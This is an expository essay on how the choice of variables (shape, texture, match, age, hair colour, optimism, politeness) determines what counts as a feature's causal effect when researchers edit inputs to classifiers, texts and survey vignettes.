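Even if there were only one way to give a cat elephant skin, we would still have to say what the remaining features are. Return to the images with a shape $s$ and a texture $t$, each 0 for cat and 1 for elephant. Define a third feature, *match*:

$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = t \\ 1 & \text{if } s \neq t \end{cases}$$

Texture and match together determine shape. If $m=0$, the shape equals the texture, and if $m=1$, it is the opposite. So we lose no information by describing each image by $(t,m)$ instead of $(s,t)$.

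If we change an ordinary cat's texture from 0 to 1 and leave everything else alone, the result depends on what "everything else" means. If it means shape, $s$ stays at 0 and the result is a cat's outline with elephant skin, so match changes from 0 to 1. If it means match, $m$ stays at 0, so shape must also change to 1 and the result is an ordinary elephant.

A classifier that follows the shape rule outputs 0 for the cat in elephant skin and 1 for the elephant. Its texture effect is therefore 0 if we hold shape fixed and 1 if we hold match fixed. Both numbers are correct, because "change the texture and nothing else" can describe either comparison.

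The training data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), so $m$ is always 0. This is no reason to prefer shape to match and, if anything, is a reason to prefer match. Shape and texture are perfectly correlated in these data, while texture and match are statistically independent, because a constant is independent of everything. A program that looks for uncorrelated features would therefore choose texture and match. Both pairs can take all four combinations of values, so independent fixability doesn't distinguish them either.

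Which feature looks like an artificial compound depends on which two we start with. Someone who started with texture and match would have to define shape as "the texture if $m=0$, and otherwise the opposite", and could dismiss it as artificial just as someone who started with shape and texture could dismiss match.

### Equivalent sets of variables

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. "Green" looks simpler only to people who don't use "grue" as a basic word.

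Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, brings this problem into causal modelling. Two particles sit at positions $P_1$ and $P_2$ on a line and have no influence on each other. One can also describe them by

$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

An intervention on one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. Suppose the particles are at positions 2 and 3, so that $C=7$ and $D=8$. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both new variables, giving $C=3$ and $D=6$. Setting $C$ to 4 while keeping $D$ at 8 requires moving both particles, to 0 and 4.

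Spirtes also gives an example with two bits. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent bits and let $C$ record whether they differ. Someone asked to change $C$ can flip either $A$ or $B$ and leave the other alone. The two options are symmetrical, so neither is the natural way to change $C$. As in the cholesterol case, the instruction is ambiguous until we name the variable that has to stay fixed, and a randomised experiment does not reveal the ambiguity.

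With the particles, there is a good physical reason to prefer positions. They belong to separate regions of space, so changing $C$ alone would require coordinating two distant particles instantly. Spirtes doubts that this argument applies widely, because properties in psychology, biology and the social sciences often occupy the same region. Shape and texture also occupy the same region of an image. The argument is a reason to prefer single pixels, but researchers also want to intervene on larger features.

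In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends the result from the two-particle case to linear structural equation models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem about machine learning in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. *Disentanglement* means recovering the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and orientation, so that each factor has its own entry in the model. *Unsupervised* methods try to do this from unlabeled images. They proved that for two or more statistically independent continuous factors $z_1, z_2, \dots$, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations that leave the joint distribution unchanged, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

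The simplest case has two independent factors with standard normal distributions. Replace them with

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The rotated factors $u$ and $v$ are also independent and standard normal. A program that draws images from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to draw them from $u$ and $v$ and still produce the same images equally often. If $z_1$ is size and $z_2$ is orientation, changing $u$ while holding $v$ fixed changes both size and orientation. Unlabelled images can't show which pair is the right one, however many there are. If the factors have other distributions, one can convert each to a standard normal, rotate the pair in the same way and convert back.

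Similarly, if shape and texture are independent bits that are each 0 half the time, then so are texture and match. So even with a complete and perfectly balanced set of images, we could not tell whether to hold shape or match fixed.

The theorem shows that a disentanglement method needs something besides the distribution of the images, such as labels for some of them or a restriction on how the factors produce the image. This doesn't rule out disentanglement, but researchers have to defend the added assumption on other grounds.

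### Which variables to prefer

*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) sets out seven criteria for good causal variables that Woodward proposed in 2016. It should be clear what would count as manipulating the variable, the manipulation should have unambiguous effects, and it should be possible whatever values the other variables have. The variables should also satisfy the causal Markov condition, by which a variable's direct causes account for its correlations with everything except its own effects. Their causal relations should be as close to deterministic as possible and stay the same when background conditions change. A causal diagram using these variables should represent the causal dependencies accurately.

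Most of these criteria don't separate shape from match. In either pair, the two features can be set independently, and together they determine the classifier's output. Stability is more useful for telling them apart. The table gives the change in output when texture goes from 0 to 1, both for the four rules that fit the training labels and for a classifier that detects mismatched images, which someone might use to spot doctored photographs.

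| Classifier | Shape stays 0 | Shape stays 1 | Match stays 0 | Match stays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| texture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both must be 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| either may be 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mismatch detector | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For the shape rule, texture has no effect if we hold shape fixed, but its effect changes sign if we hold match fixed. Stability therefore favours shape and texture. For the mismatch detector, it favours texture and match, and for the other three rules the result is a tie. So the criterion's answer depends on the classifier, and applying it requires the classifier's outputs on the images that natural data lack.

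The column in which match stays at 0 shows a better reason for holding shape fixed. All four rules that fit the training labels have an effect of 1 there, because the comparison is between an ordinary cat and an ordinary elephant, and every rule labels both correctly. Holding match at 0 therefore can't help a researcher find out which of these rules the network learned, but holding shape fixed can. This reason depends on the researcher's question, not on the images, so it would not persuade someone testing a detector of doctored photographs.

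In *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) tries to exclude artificial variables on metaphysical grounds. Suppose a woman who is allergic to apples has a headache but no rash, and has eaten no apples and taken no painkiller. Let a variable equal 1 if she eats apples *or* takes no painkiller, so that it is now 1. If we give her a painkiller but hold this variable at 1, she has to eat an apple, and she gets a rash. By Woodward's test, her headache would then seem causally relevant to her rash. Holding match fixed has the same consequence, since changing the texture then forces a change of shape.

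Hoffmann-Kolss allows some variables defined with "or", such as "eats apples or apple products". Its alternatives share a causal power, since both can cause a rash in people with the allergy, whereas eating apples and not taking a painkiller share no relevant power. An experimenter need only consider variables whose alternatives share a power relevant to the outcome. This works well for allergies, where we already know a lot about apples and painkillers. With classifiers, it has the same problem as stability, because we can find out whether the alternatives share a power only by testing the classifier. The two kinds of mismatched image share a power to trigger the mismatch detector, but they share no such power over the shape rule.

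### Simplicity, available edits and perception

Simplicity often seems to favour the right variables. Spirtes shows that when one variable simply causes another, translating the pair into mixtures like $C$ and $D$ can produce a model in which each variable causes the other, which is a reason to prefer the original pair. For a classifier, though, which rule is simpler depends on the variables we start with. If we start with shape $s$ and texture $t$, the shape rule is just "$s$", and the mismatch detector is a comparison of $s$ with $t$. If we start with $t$ and mismatch $m$, the mismatch detector is just "$m$", and the shape rule is "$t$ if $m=0$, otherwise the opposite".

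We might use pixels as a neutral vocabulary for describing features. To compute whether shape and texture match, a program would ordinarily compute both and compare them, which takes more work than computing shape alone. That is some reason to prefer shape to the match as a variable. But by the same standard, average brightness is a far better variable than either shape or texture, and so is the value of the top left pixel. We can use simplicity in terms of pixels to choose between two features that already interest us, but we can't use it to determine which features those are.

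Another suggestion is to choose the variables that people can manipulate. Physics limits what anyone can do to two distant particles, but it doesn't limit edits to an image file in this way, since any array of pixels is as easy to submit as any other. Editing software does make some changes easier than others. A program may be good at replacing surfaces while keeping outlines, which helps if the goal is to hold shape fixed. But holding match fixed is even easier, because an ordinary photograph of an elephant is enough.

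Rice argues that researchers choose variables largely according to the data, measurements and mathematical techniques available to them. In Rice's view, Woodward's criteria work for causal models but don't help scientists with other aims, whereas every modeller has limited resources. Rice concludes that we should be modest about the variables in successful models. They may be the best available without being the natural ones. The same caution applies to image features. If experiments mostly concern texture because programs for changing texture exist, the number of those experiments is not evidence that networks divide images into texture and everything else.

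Human perception seems a more promising guide. People readily describe a picture by its shape and surface, and experiments often test whether a network relies on what people rely on. In those experiments, human judgments properly define the features. But they don't clearly rule out the match between shape and surface as another feature, since people can see at first glance that a cat with elephant skin looks wrong. They also don't ensure that the classifier responds in the same way to all the images that people would describe in the same words.

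We could instead let the classifier define the features. *Causal feature learning* (Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, 2017) describes a framework for discovering high-level causal relations from low-level data, such as pixels. One way is to group all the inputs that have the same effect on the outcome and treat group membership as the variable. The variable's effects are then determinate by construction. But if the classifier returns only a label, the groups are just "images that it labels cat" and "images that it labels elephant". Saying that membership of the first group makes the classifier output "cat" is true but explains nothing. To explain the output, we have to describe the groups in other terms, and the choice of terms is open again.

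### Reproducible definitions

Some researchers may conclude that no choice of variables is uniquely right, and that they should aim for definitions others can reproduce. They may reason that causal inference begins only once someone has chosen the variables. Its methods can test whether sentiment affects a prediction, but they don't define "sentiment". Someone has to decide what the word covers and check examples to see whether the measurements fit.

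In practice, a researcher would write the definition in plain language, such as "how unfavourable the reviewer is to the product itself, ignoring complaints about delivery". A language model then scores each text by that definition, and people check a sample of the scores by hand. The researcher publishes the definition and the checks along with the code. A critic who thinks complaints about delivery should count can change the definition, rerun the scoring and see whether the result still holds. An instruction to rewrite a review can serve the same purpose as a written definition.

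Even with statistical methods that seem to find the factors from the data alone, such as unsupervised learning, someone still has to choose the data, how to encode them and what structure to look for, such as statistical independence. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues greatly strengthens this point by showing that independence alone leaves infinitely many sets of factors to choose from.

A more serious objection is that a definition can be reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. If a language model scores reviews as more hostile because they are badly spelled, every laboratory that uses it will get the same wrong scores. Checking by hand will catch this only if the sample includes badly spelled praise and the checkers agree on what counts as hostile. A precise definition of sentiment also doesn't settle which other features to keep constant. Two laboratories with identical definitions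 could still disagree because one keeps the length of the review constant and the other keeps the number of complaints constant, so each has to publish a list of the features it keeps constant.

"Subjective" is also too strong a word for some of these choices. A researcher can choose to ask about the shape rule or about doctored photographs. But a researcher who asks which of the four rules a network learned can't find out by holding match at 0, and that follows from arithmetic. Reproducibility doesn't exclude match, which is as easy to define and label as shape. But reproducibility does let a reader see that one laboratory's "texture has no effect" and another's "changing the texture flips the label" can both be true of the same classifier.

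## Should other features stay fixed or change as they naturally would?

A laboratory that publishes a list of the features it keeps constant must first decide which features to include. For example, to test how age affects a program that analyzes photographs of faces, it might edit the photographs to make people look older. It could keep each person's hair color or let the hair turn grey. Both edits have defenders, and they can lead to different conclusions about the program.

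### The case for keeping everything else fixed

On one view, a valid edit changes only the target feature, even if other features usually change with it. The main argument is that otherwise we don't know which feature to act on. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the example of machine-written texts that contain factual errors and may also use inflammatory language. Readers may react to either. If we compare texts that have errors with texts that don't, we measure some of both effects, and we can't tell from the result whether to correct the facts, tone down the language or do both.

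The same applies to the program that reads faces. If an edit gives a man both wrinkles and grey hair and the output changes, either could be the cause. Keeping his hair brown rules out the hair. The researcher also doesn't need a theory of ageing, only to check that the hair hasn't changed. On this view, it doesn't matter that few old men have brown hair, because constructed inputs are meant to supply rare combinations.

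### The case for letting consequences follow

The rival view is that an edit doesn't change a person's age unless it also changes the consequences of ageing. A photograph shows age only through signs such as wrinkles, grey hair and looser skin, so an editor who had to keep all of them fixed would have nothing left to change. If the editor may change the wrinkles but not the hair, the experiment measures the effect of wrinkles, and calling this the effect of age is misleading.

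Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, turn this view into a method. They treat an edit as a counterfactual question, such as what the photograph would look like if the person had been older. To answer it, they start from a causal diagram of the scene. In their example, age affects hair colour. Age and gender don't affect each other, but they are correlated because the photographs include many older men and younger women. Making a woman older may therefore turn her hair grey, but it must not turn her into a man. Turning her hair grey must not change her age, just as dyeing it wouldn't.

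A program that has learned only correlations may change her gender anyway. This suggests a third policy to compare, in which the editor lets everything change that usually comes with the target feature, including its causes.

| Edit | Keep everything else fixed | Let consequences follow | Let everything correlated follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the person older | hair and gender stay | hair may turn grey, gender stays | hair may turn grey, gender may change |
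| Turn the hair grey | age and gender stay | age and gender stay | age and gender may change |
| Change the gender | age and hair stay | age and hair stay | age and hair may change |

Keeping everything fixed and letting consequences follow differ only for age, because it is the only one of the three features that affects another.

Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, give a general rule. Let $X$ be the target feature, $N$ the features that $X$ doesn't affect, and $D$ the features that it does. When an editor sets $X$ to $x'$, the probability that image $i$ becomes image $i'$ is

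$$P(i'_{x'} \mid i) = \mathbf{1}[X(i') = x'] \cdot \mathbf{1}[N(i') = N(i)] \cdot P(D_{x'} = D(i') \mid \text{all features of } i).$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The target feature has to take its new value, and the features it doesn't affect have to keep their old ones. The features it does affect should change as often as they would in the world. For example, if an editor adds rain to an image of a woman standing in a sunny garden, her age and pose have to stay the same, but she should be holding an umbrella in some of the edited images. Pan and Bareinboim object that popular text-guided editors try to preserve everything except the requested change, which leaves her without an umbrella.

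### What photographs leave open

An editor who accepts this rule needs to know how often the umbrella should appear or the hair turn grey. Pan and Bareinboim prove that photographs and their labels almost never determine the edited image. Many causal processes would produce the same photographs with the same frequencies but imply different results for an edit. Knowing the causal diagram rules out some of these processes, but Pan and Bareinboim prove that this still isn't enough to determine the edited image.

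One reason the data may not show how other features would change is that most features have no label. If nobody has labelled wrinkles or smiles, the data don't show whether age affects them or merely occurs with them. The other reason applies even to labelled features. In Pan and Bareinboim's example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Among 100 young people, then, 20 have grey hair and 80 don't. If all 100 had been old, 40 would have had grey hair, but we don't know which 40. If the 20 who are already grey would still be grey, the other 20 come from the 80, so a young person without grey hair has a 25% chance of having it when old. If none of the first 20 would be grey, all 40 come from the 80, and the chance is 50%. Photographs of different people at different ages are consistent with any chance from 25% to 50%.

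The second possibility is strange, because men would lose their grey hair as they aged. If we assume that this never happens, the chance of turning grey is exactly 25%, so the assumption narrows the answer more than any number of further photographs would. Pan and Bareinboim don't make this assumption, and it is false in the process they invented for the example. The true chance there is 40%, so 32 of the 80 turn grey and 12 of the 20 grey men stop being grey.

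The uncertainty is about individual photographs. In this example, the diagram and the data still determine the average, because making all 100 men old raises the number with grey hair from 20 to 40 in every case. A researcher who only wants the average effect of age on a program that reads hair colour doesn't need to know which men turn grey.

### Bounds and a list of features that matter

Since the exact answer can't be determined, Pan and Bareinboim relax the problem in two ways. First, the user names the features that matter, called the care set, and the edited images only have to get those right. Second, an image-generating program can give these features any probability within the range that the data and the diagram allow, here 25% to 50%, even if it doesn't match the true one. They prove that any such program meets this standard if it reproduces the natural data and respects the diagram.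 An editor that never adds grey hair fails because its probability of 0 is outside the range.

One test of this used handwritten digits, some with a blue bar across the top. Higher digits were more often red, though neither digit nor colour affected the other, while a higher digit made the bar less likely. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red and, at least 66% of the time, remove the bar. The paper's program stayed within this range, and three others did not. One kept the colour but never removed the bar. Another often changed the colour and hardly ever removed the bar.

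This was a favourable test, because Pan and Bareinboim had built the data and knew their diagram was correct. For photographs of faces, someone has to supply the diagram, and the guarantee holds only if that diagram is correct. The care set is also risky for anyone testing a classifier. If it contains only age and gender, the method allows an edit to age to add a smile as well. The classifier may respond to the smile, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the response to age. To prevent this, the care set has to include everything that might affect the classifier, but the researcher doesn't know what those features are.

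The newer method relies less on labels. Pan and Bareinboim adapt Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, without retraining it. In theory, their approach keeps even unlabelled features fixed if the target doesn't affect them, but the program has no list of those features, so it estimates which changes to cancel by comparing an edit with its reverse. In their examples, changing sun to rain adds an umbrella and softens the shadows, changing summer to autumn puts warmer clothes on a person, and moving someone from a grocery shop to a garden removes the grocery bag. These results look sensible, but there are too few to show whether umbrellas, for example, appear as often as they should.

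### Natural and isolated effects of a text

Research on texts has a similar dispute, with one important difference. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, let everything vary that usually comes with the target feature, whether or not the target causes it. Their example is optimism, which tends to occur with positive emotion. Let $t = 1$ if a text is optimistic and $t = 0$ if it isn't, let $r$ stand for all its remaining features, and let $Y(t,r)$ be readers' average response. The *natural effect* of optimism is

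$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = E_{r \sim P(r \mid t=1)}[Y(1,r)] - E_{r \sim P(r \mid t=0)}[Y(0,r)].$$

The first term uses the remaining features as they occur in optimistic texts, and the second uses them as they occur in texts that are not optimistic. The effect of optimism therefore includes part of the effect of positive emotion.

The *isolated effect*, which the same researchers defined formally two years later, uses one distribution $P^*$ of the remaining features for both terms:

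$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = E_{r \sim P^*}[Y(1,r) - Y(0,r)].$$

The remaining features can differ from one text to the next, but each text has the same ones with and without optimism.

The two effects can even have opposite signs. In a hypothetical example, readers score 100 charity letters from 0 to 10 for how convincing they are. Positive emotion is the only other feature that affects the score, and readers find optimism glib, especially in a letter with little positive emotion.

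| Letters | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| optimistic, with positive emotion | 40 | 7 |
| optimistic, without it | 10 | 2 |
| not optimistic, with positive emotion | 10 | 8 |
| not optimistic, without it | 40 | 5 |

The optimistic letters score 6.0 on average and the others 5.6, so the natural effect of optimism is +0.4. But optimism lowers the score by 1 in letters with positive emotion and by 3 in letters without it. Half of all the letters have positive emotion, so the isolated effect is the average of the two, −2.

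That figure depends on the choice of $P^*$. Lin and colleagues suggest two practical choices, the distribution in the whole collection and the distribution among texts that have the target feature. The first gives an isolated effect of −2. With the second, 80% of the letters have positive emotion and the isolated effect is −1.4. This second value is also one part of the natural effect. The other part comes from positive emotion, which is 60 percentage points more common in optimistic letters than in the others and adds 3 points in a letter without optimism. That contributes 1.8 points, so the natural effect is −1.4 + 1.8 = +0.4.

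The natural and isolated effects are both valid, and which one to use depends on the decision. If the charity is choosing which of two piles of letters to send, the natural effect is the right one, because each letter arrives with all its features. If an editor is adding an optimistic sentence to letters that are otherwise finished, the isolated effect is the right one. If the charity plans to tell its writers to be more optimistic, we need to know whether optimism makes them write with more emotion. Perhaps cheerful people tend to write with both optimism and emotion, and a gloomy writer who follows the instruction will produce an optimistic but unemotional letter. The natural effect doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is a poor guide to the results of the instruction.

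Lin and colleagues preferred the natural effect in 2023 because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so its effect without the emotion may be hard to interpret. This concern has some merit, since only ten of the charity's letters are optimistic and cold, and if there were none, we couldn't learn from the letters how readers respond to that combination. But the natural effect is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the collection. Lin and colleagues found that internet slang, words expressing insight and mentions of family made comments on the social network Gab seem less hateful, but none of the three had a significant effect on Reddit. Slang may work differently on the two sites, or it may appear alongside different features, and we can't tell which from the natural effect alone.

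### Splitting a text into parts

The isolated effect requires dividing a text into the target feature and everything else. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) divides the text by what produced it. Let $A$ be the attribute under study, such as a negative attitude, and $Z$ the writer's other concerns, such as the product. Then $X_A$ is the part of the text that depends only on $A$, $X_Z$ the part that depends only on $Z$, and $X_{A \wedge Z}$ the part that depends on both together.

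In the review "Awful. This kettle leaks," the word "awful" expresses the negative attitude and would suit any product. "Kettle" comes from the product. "Leaks" depends on both the attitude and the product, since a satisfied customer wouldn't write it and neither would someone who disliked a novel.

Gui and Veitch study a *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of the attribute through $X_A$ alone:

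$$\text{CDE} = E_{X_{A \wedge Z},\, X_Z \mid A=1}\big[E[Y \mid X_{A \wedge Z}, X_Z, do(A=1)] - E[Y \mid X_{A \wedge Z}, X_Z, do(A=0)]\big].$$

The outer average runs over texts that have the attribute. For each text, the formula changes the attribute but keeps the other two parts the same. In the kettle example, it compares "Awful. This kettle leaks." with something like "Wonderful. This kettle leaks."

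Holding the whole text fixed would also fix the attitude, because the text determines it. The split avoids this problem by setting $X_A$ aside, which leaves a remainder that may be compatible with either attitude, so we can compare the two. But "leaks" on its own nearly reveals that the review is negative, and where the remainder does reveal the attitude, the problem returns. The second version of the review also sounds sarcastic, but Gui and Veitch's proof assumes that readers always recognise the writer's attitude. Even where the method works, the controlled direct effect of negativity is closer to the effect of a negative tone. It leaves out the effect of the specific complaint, which is probably what a shopper most wants to know.

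This may be the right quantity for politeness. Gui and Veitch applied the method to complaints that consumers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that passes them on to the companies, to test whether polite complaints were more likely to get a response within 15 days. In the raw data, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one. After adjusting for the rest of the text, they estimated that politeness raised the chance by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 23.

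The reversal resembles the one in the charity's letters, but the exact figures may be unreliable. When Gui and Veitch simulated data with a known effect, their 95% intervals contained it only 57% to 87% of the time, depending on the setting. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) had already studied the bureau's complaints in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*. They found that polite complaints were 3 points *more* likely to get a timely response before any adjustment, and about 10 points more likely after it. Gui and Veitch followed their procedure. Both studies found that politeness helps and that adjustment makes the estimated effect larger, but their raw associations had opposite signs.

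### The writer, the text and the reader

Changing the politeness of a complaint could mean at least three things. Someone could tell the writer to be polite, edit the finished text, or somehow give the reader the impression that the writer was polite. Pryzant and colleagues define one effect for the writer's intention, $T$, and another for the reader's perception, $\tilde{T}$:

$$\psi_{\text{writer}} = E[Y; do(T=1)] - E[Y; do(T=0)]$$

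$$\psi_{\text{reader}} = E[Y; do(\tilde{T}=1)] - E[Y; do(\tilde{T}=0)]$$

Pryzant and colleagues want to measure the effect of the politeness a writer intends, because one can instruct a writer to be polite and observe the result. But the reader decides how quickly to respond, based only on what the text conveys. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the effects of intended and perceived politeness are equal, and can be calculated from ordinary data, under three conditions. The text has to account for everything that influences both the perceived politeness and the response. The reader has to perceive politeness exactly when the writer intended it. Complaints that otherwise convey the same things to the reader have to include some that seem polite and some that don't.

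If a reader takes "Thank you so much for losing my mortgage payment" at face value, the politeness they perceive differs from what the writer intended. The causal diagram also assumes, less obviously, that a writer's politeness may be correlated with other properties, such as length, but doesn't affect them. An instruction to be polite would then leave the length of the complaint unchanged. If politeness in fact makes people write longer complaints, the instruction changes the length too, and the effect of the writer's politeness includes that change. Changing the writer's politeness thus resembles Pan and Bareinboim's approach to photographs, where the edit acts on the image file but imitates a change in the scene. Someone who edits the words directly can choose whether to let the length change.

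Researchers rarely observe intentions or perceptions, so they label each text with a program or a word list. Pryzant and colleagues show that labelling errors shrink the estimated effect but don't reverse it if the estimate adjusts for the rest of the text, the labels are better than chance, and the effect has the same sign for all texts. They simulated a difficult case in which positive reviews lowered the chance of a click by 15 percentage points. An estimate that ignored the rest of the text gave an increase of 6.3 points. Their full method gave an increase of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3, so it avoided the false conclusion that positive reviews raise the chance of a click but missed the large decrease.

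### What readers infer from one changed word

Even when two texts differ in only one feature, readers may infer other differences. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined an experiment by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks on why democracies seldom fight each other. Participants read about a country developing nuclear weapons, which was described either as a democracy or as not a democracy, and said whether they would support attacking it. Democracies are more often rich, European and allied with the United States, so participants who read that the country was a democracy had reason to expect these things too.

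Two versions of a text are *information equivalent* if they leave each reader with the same beliefs about the background, meaning features that the target feature doesn't affect in the world. If $B_i(z)$ stands for reader $i$'s background beliefs after version $z$, the condition is

$$B_i(1) = B_i(0) \quad \text{for every reader } i.$$

Pan and Bareinboim's rule for unaffected features in images can also apply to a reader's beliefs. A country's continent was fixed long before its system of government, so calling the country a democracy shouldn't make the reader think it is in Europe. The reader's beliefs about the consequences of democracy may change.

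Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans in July 2015, using three versions of the story. The basic version gave little information about the country beyond whether it was a democracy. The second added details about its military strength, trade and alliances. In the third, the country had been a fragile democracy until an officer shot the president. Either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and the country stayed a democracy. Because the form of government depended on the path of a bullet, readers should have no reason to infer the country's location or wealth from it. The researchers then asked about ten background features, such as region, religion and oil reserves. They asked what these had been ten years earlier, so that participants would not treat them as results of democracy.

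In the basic version, the word "democracy" shifted participants' beliefs about all ten features toward what is typical of real democracies. Asking participants to think of the situation in general terms had little effect. The added details reduced the differences for the features they mentioned and for closely related ones, but not for region, wealth, religion, race or oil. The assassination story reduced the differences most, even for some features that the second version had specified.

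All three versions still showed that people are less willing to attack a democracy, with a slightly larger estimated effect in the assassination story. So the readers' inferences didn't create the result in this case, though the basic version alone couldn't have shown that. Political Violence at a Glance describes another survey experiment in which short stories produced stronger effects than long ones, a difference that was attributed to the same kind of inference.

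Neither remedy always works. Adding details soon produces countries that nobody can imagine, such as a Western European democracy that uses sharia law in criminal trials. It can even make the problem worse. If the story places the country in the Middle East, readers may infer more about its religion from the word "democracy" than they did before, because democracy and religion are more strongly correlated there than in the world as a whole. Random events can also change other beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues also tested a story in which a company gave out free childcare places by lottery. Winning or losing still changed what participants believed about the company, possibly because winners assumed that there were many places and losers that there were few. And the assassination story shows the effect of democracy only in countries where a single assassination could end it, so it can't show the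 effect in a country like Belgium.

Inferences of this kind are a problem for political scientists because they want to know the effect of one belief, but they are less of a problem for someone studying a classifier. Suppose a classifier has learned that fur goes with cats, so it reads a blurry outline as a cat's whenever the outline is filled with fur. This is one way texture affects the classifier's output, and the researcher wants to include it. The edit is still valid if the outline in the image has stayed the same.

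### Choosing by purpose

Whether to keep other features fixed depends on the question. Suppose the program that reads faces outputs 1 if the person has grey hair and 0 otherwise, with the proportions from Pan and Bareinboim's example. If we make people older but keep their hair as it was, the output never changes. If we let their hair change with age, the share of 1s rises from 20% to 40%. An engineer needs the first result to find out which part of the image the program uses, while an auditor needs the second to find out whether people would get different results because they are older. An auditor who kept the hair fixed would clear a program that treats old people differently by looking at their hair.

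The natural effect is not a reliable answer to either question. In the same example, 34% of men and 30% of women have grey hair, only because more of the men are old. The natural effect of gender on the output is therefore 4 percentage points, even though changing a person's gender would not change the output. The figure is still useful for predicting how often the program will output 1 for the men and the women in this population.

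The natural effect can be useless for finding out which feature a classifier has learned. If cats always have fur and elephants always have wrinkled skin, measuring it means comparing ordinary cats with ordinary elephants, which is as uninformative as holding the match between texture and shape fixed. The researcher has to change the texture alone. Letting the consequences of that change follow would give nearly the same edit for a short-haired cat, but a long-haired cat's outline would shrink with its fur, and either change could then explain a new label.

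## Which assumptions turn responses to edited inputs into effects of a feature?

If a researcher replaces a cat's fur with elephant skin in a photograph and the classifier's label changes, the researcher knows that the edit changed the label. Concluding that the *texture* changed it requires further assumptions, most of which statisticians worked out to study medicines and job-training programmes. Hidden common causes are usually their biggest problem, but these can't affect the comparison when the outcome is a fixed classifier's output. The main difficulty here is justifying the assumption that the two images differ only in texture.

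### Three standard assumptions

Lin and colleagues adapt three common assumptions to text so they can estimate the isolated effect, which is defined with one fixed distribution for the remaining features. As before, $t$ is 1 if a text has the target feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ stands for the remaining features. $Y(t,r)$ is now a single reader's response.

1. *Consistency*: a reader's observed response to a text with features $t$ and $r$ equals $Y(t,r)$.
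2. *No unmeasured confounding*: among texts with the same $r$, the presence of the target feature is independent of how the readers would respond to any given text.
3. *Overlap*: $0 < P(t=1 \mid r) < 1$ for every $r$ that occurs.

In the charity letters, the target feature was optimism. A charity that sends its optimistic letters to its most generous donors violates the second assumption, and one whose optimistic letters all contain positive emotion violates the third. Consistency requires that a reader would respond in the same way to any two letters with the same $t$ and $r$. If readers dislike long letters and $r$ doesn't include length, $Y(t,r)$ has no single value.

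Random assignment removes confounding in experiments with people. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) uses a study in which each participant read randomly chosen biographies of political candidates and rated them from 0 to 100. A fixed classifier $f$ doesn't need random assignment, because its response to an input $x$ is the constant $f(x)$, which is independent of how the researcher chose the inputs. A chatbot with memory of earlier conversations isn't fixed in this sense, because it may respond to the same question differently the second time.

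So we always know the effect of replacing one whole input with another. To speak of features, we also need the target feature's effect to be determinate, so that some function $\varphi$ satisfies

$$f(x) = \varphi(t(x), r(x))$$

for every input in the comparison. Anything else that affects the output breaks this equation, including traces of the editing itself. Suppose the program that adds elephant skin also leaves a faint grid of brighter pixels that people can't see. The classifier's score for "cat" is 0.95 on the original photograph and 0.55 on the edited one. When the same program replaces the fur with identical fur, the score is 0.70. The program's side effects therefore account for 0.25 of the drop of 0.40. Choosing at random which cats to edit wouldn't have revealed this, because every edited cat has the grid. Reber and colleagues rewrite texts twice for this reason, so that both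 sides of the comparison carry the traces.

### Separability

Even if $t$ and $r$ cover everything that matters, it must be possible to change one and leave the other alone. Imai and Nakamura call this *separability*. Besides the equation above, with a person's response in place of $f$, their definition has two halves:

1. There is no function $h$ for which $t(x) = h(r(x))$ for some $x$.
2. There are no functions $q$ and $k$ for which $r(x) = k(t(x), q(x))$ for all $x$ and $k(1, q(x')) \neq k(0, q(x'))$ for some $x'$.

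The first half should mean that the remaining features never determine the target feature, and the second half that changing the target feature doesn't change the remaining ones. Taken literally, though, the formulas exclude nearly everything. The first half always fails, because a function $h$ that always returns 1 agrees with $t$ on any text that has the target feature. For the second half, let $t$ be texture, $r$ shape and $q$ the match between them. Texture and match together determine shape, and changing texture while holding match fixed changes shape. The formula would therefore disqualify shape as a remaining feature, even though an editor can change texture and keep shape.

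Imai and Nakamura also put the second half another way, which avoids this problem:

$$P(r \mid do(t=1)) = P(r \mid do(t=0)) = P(r).$$

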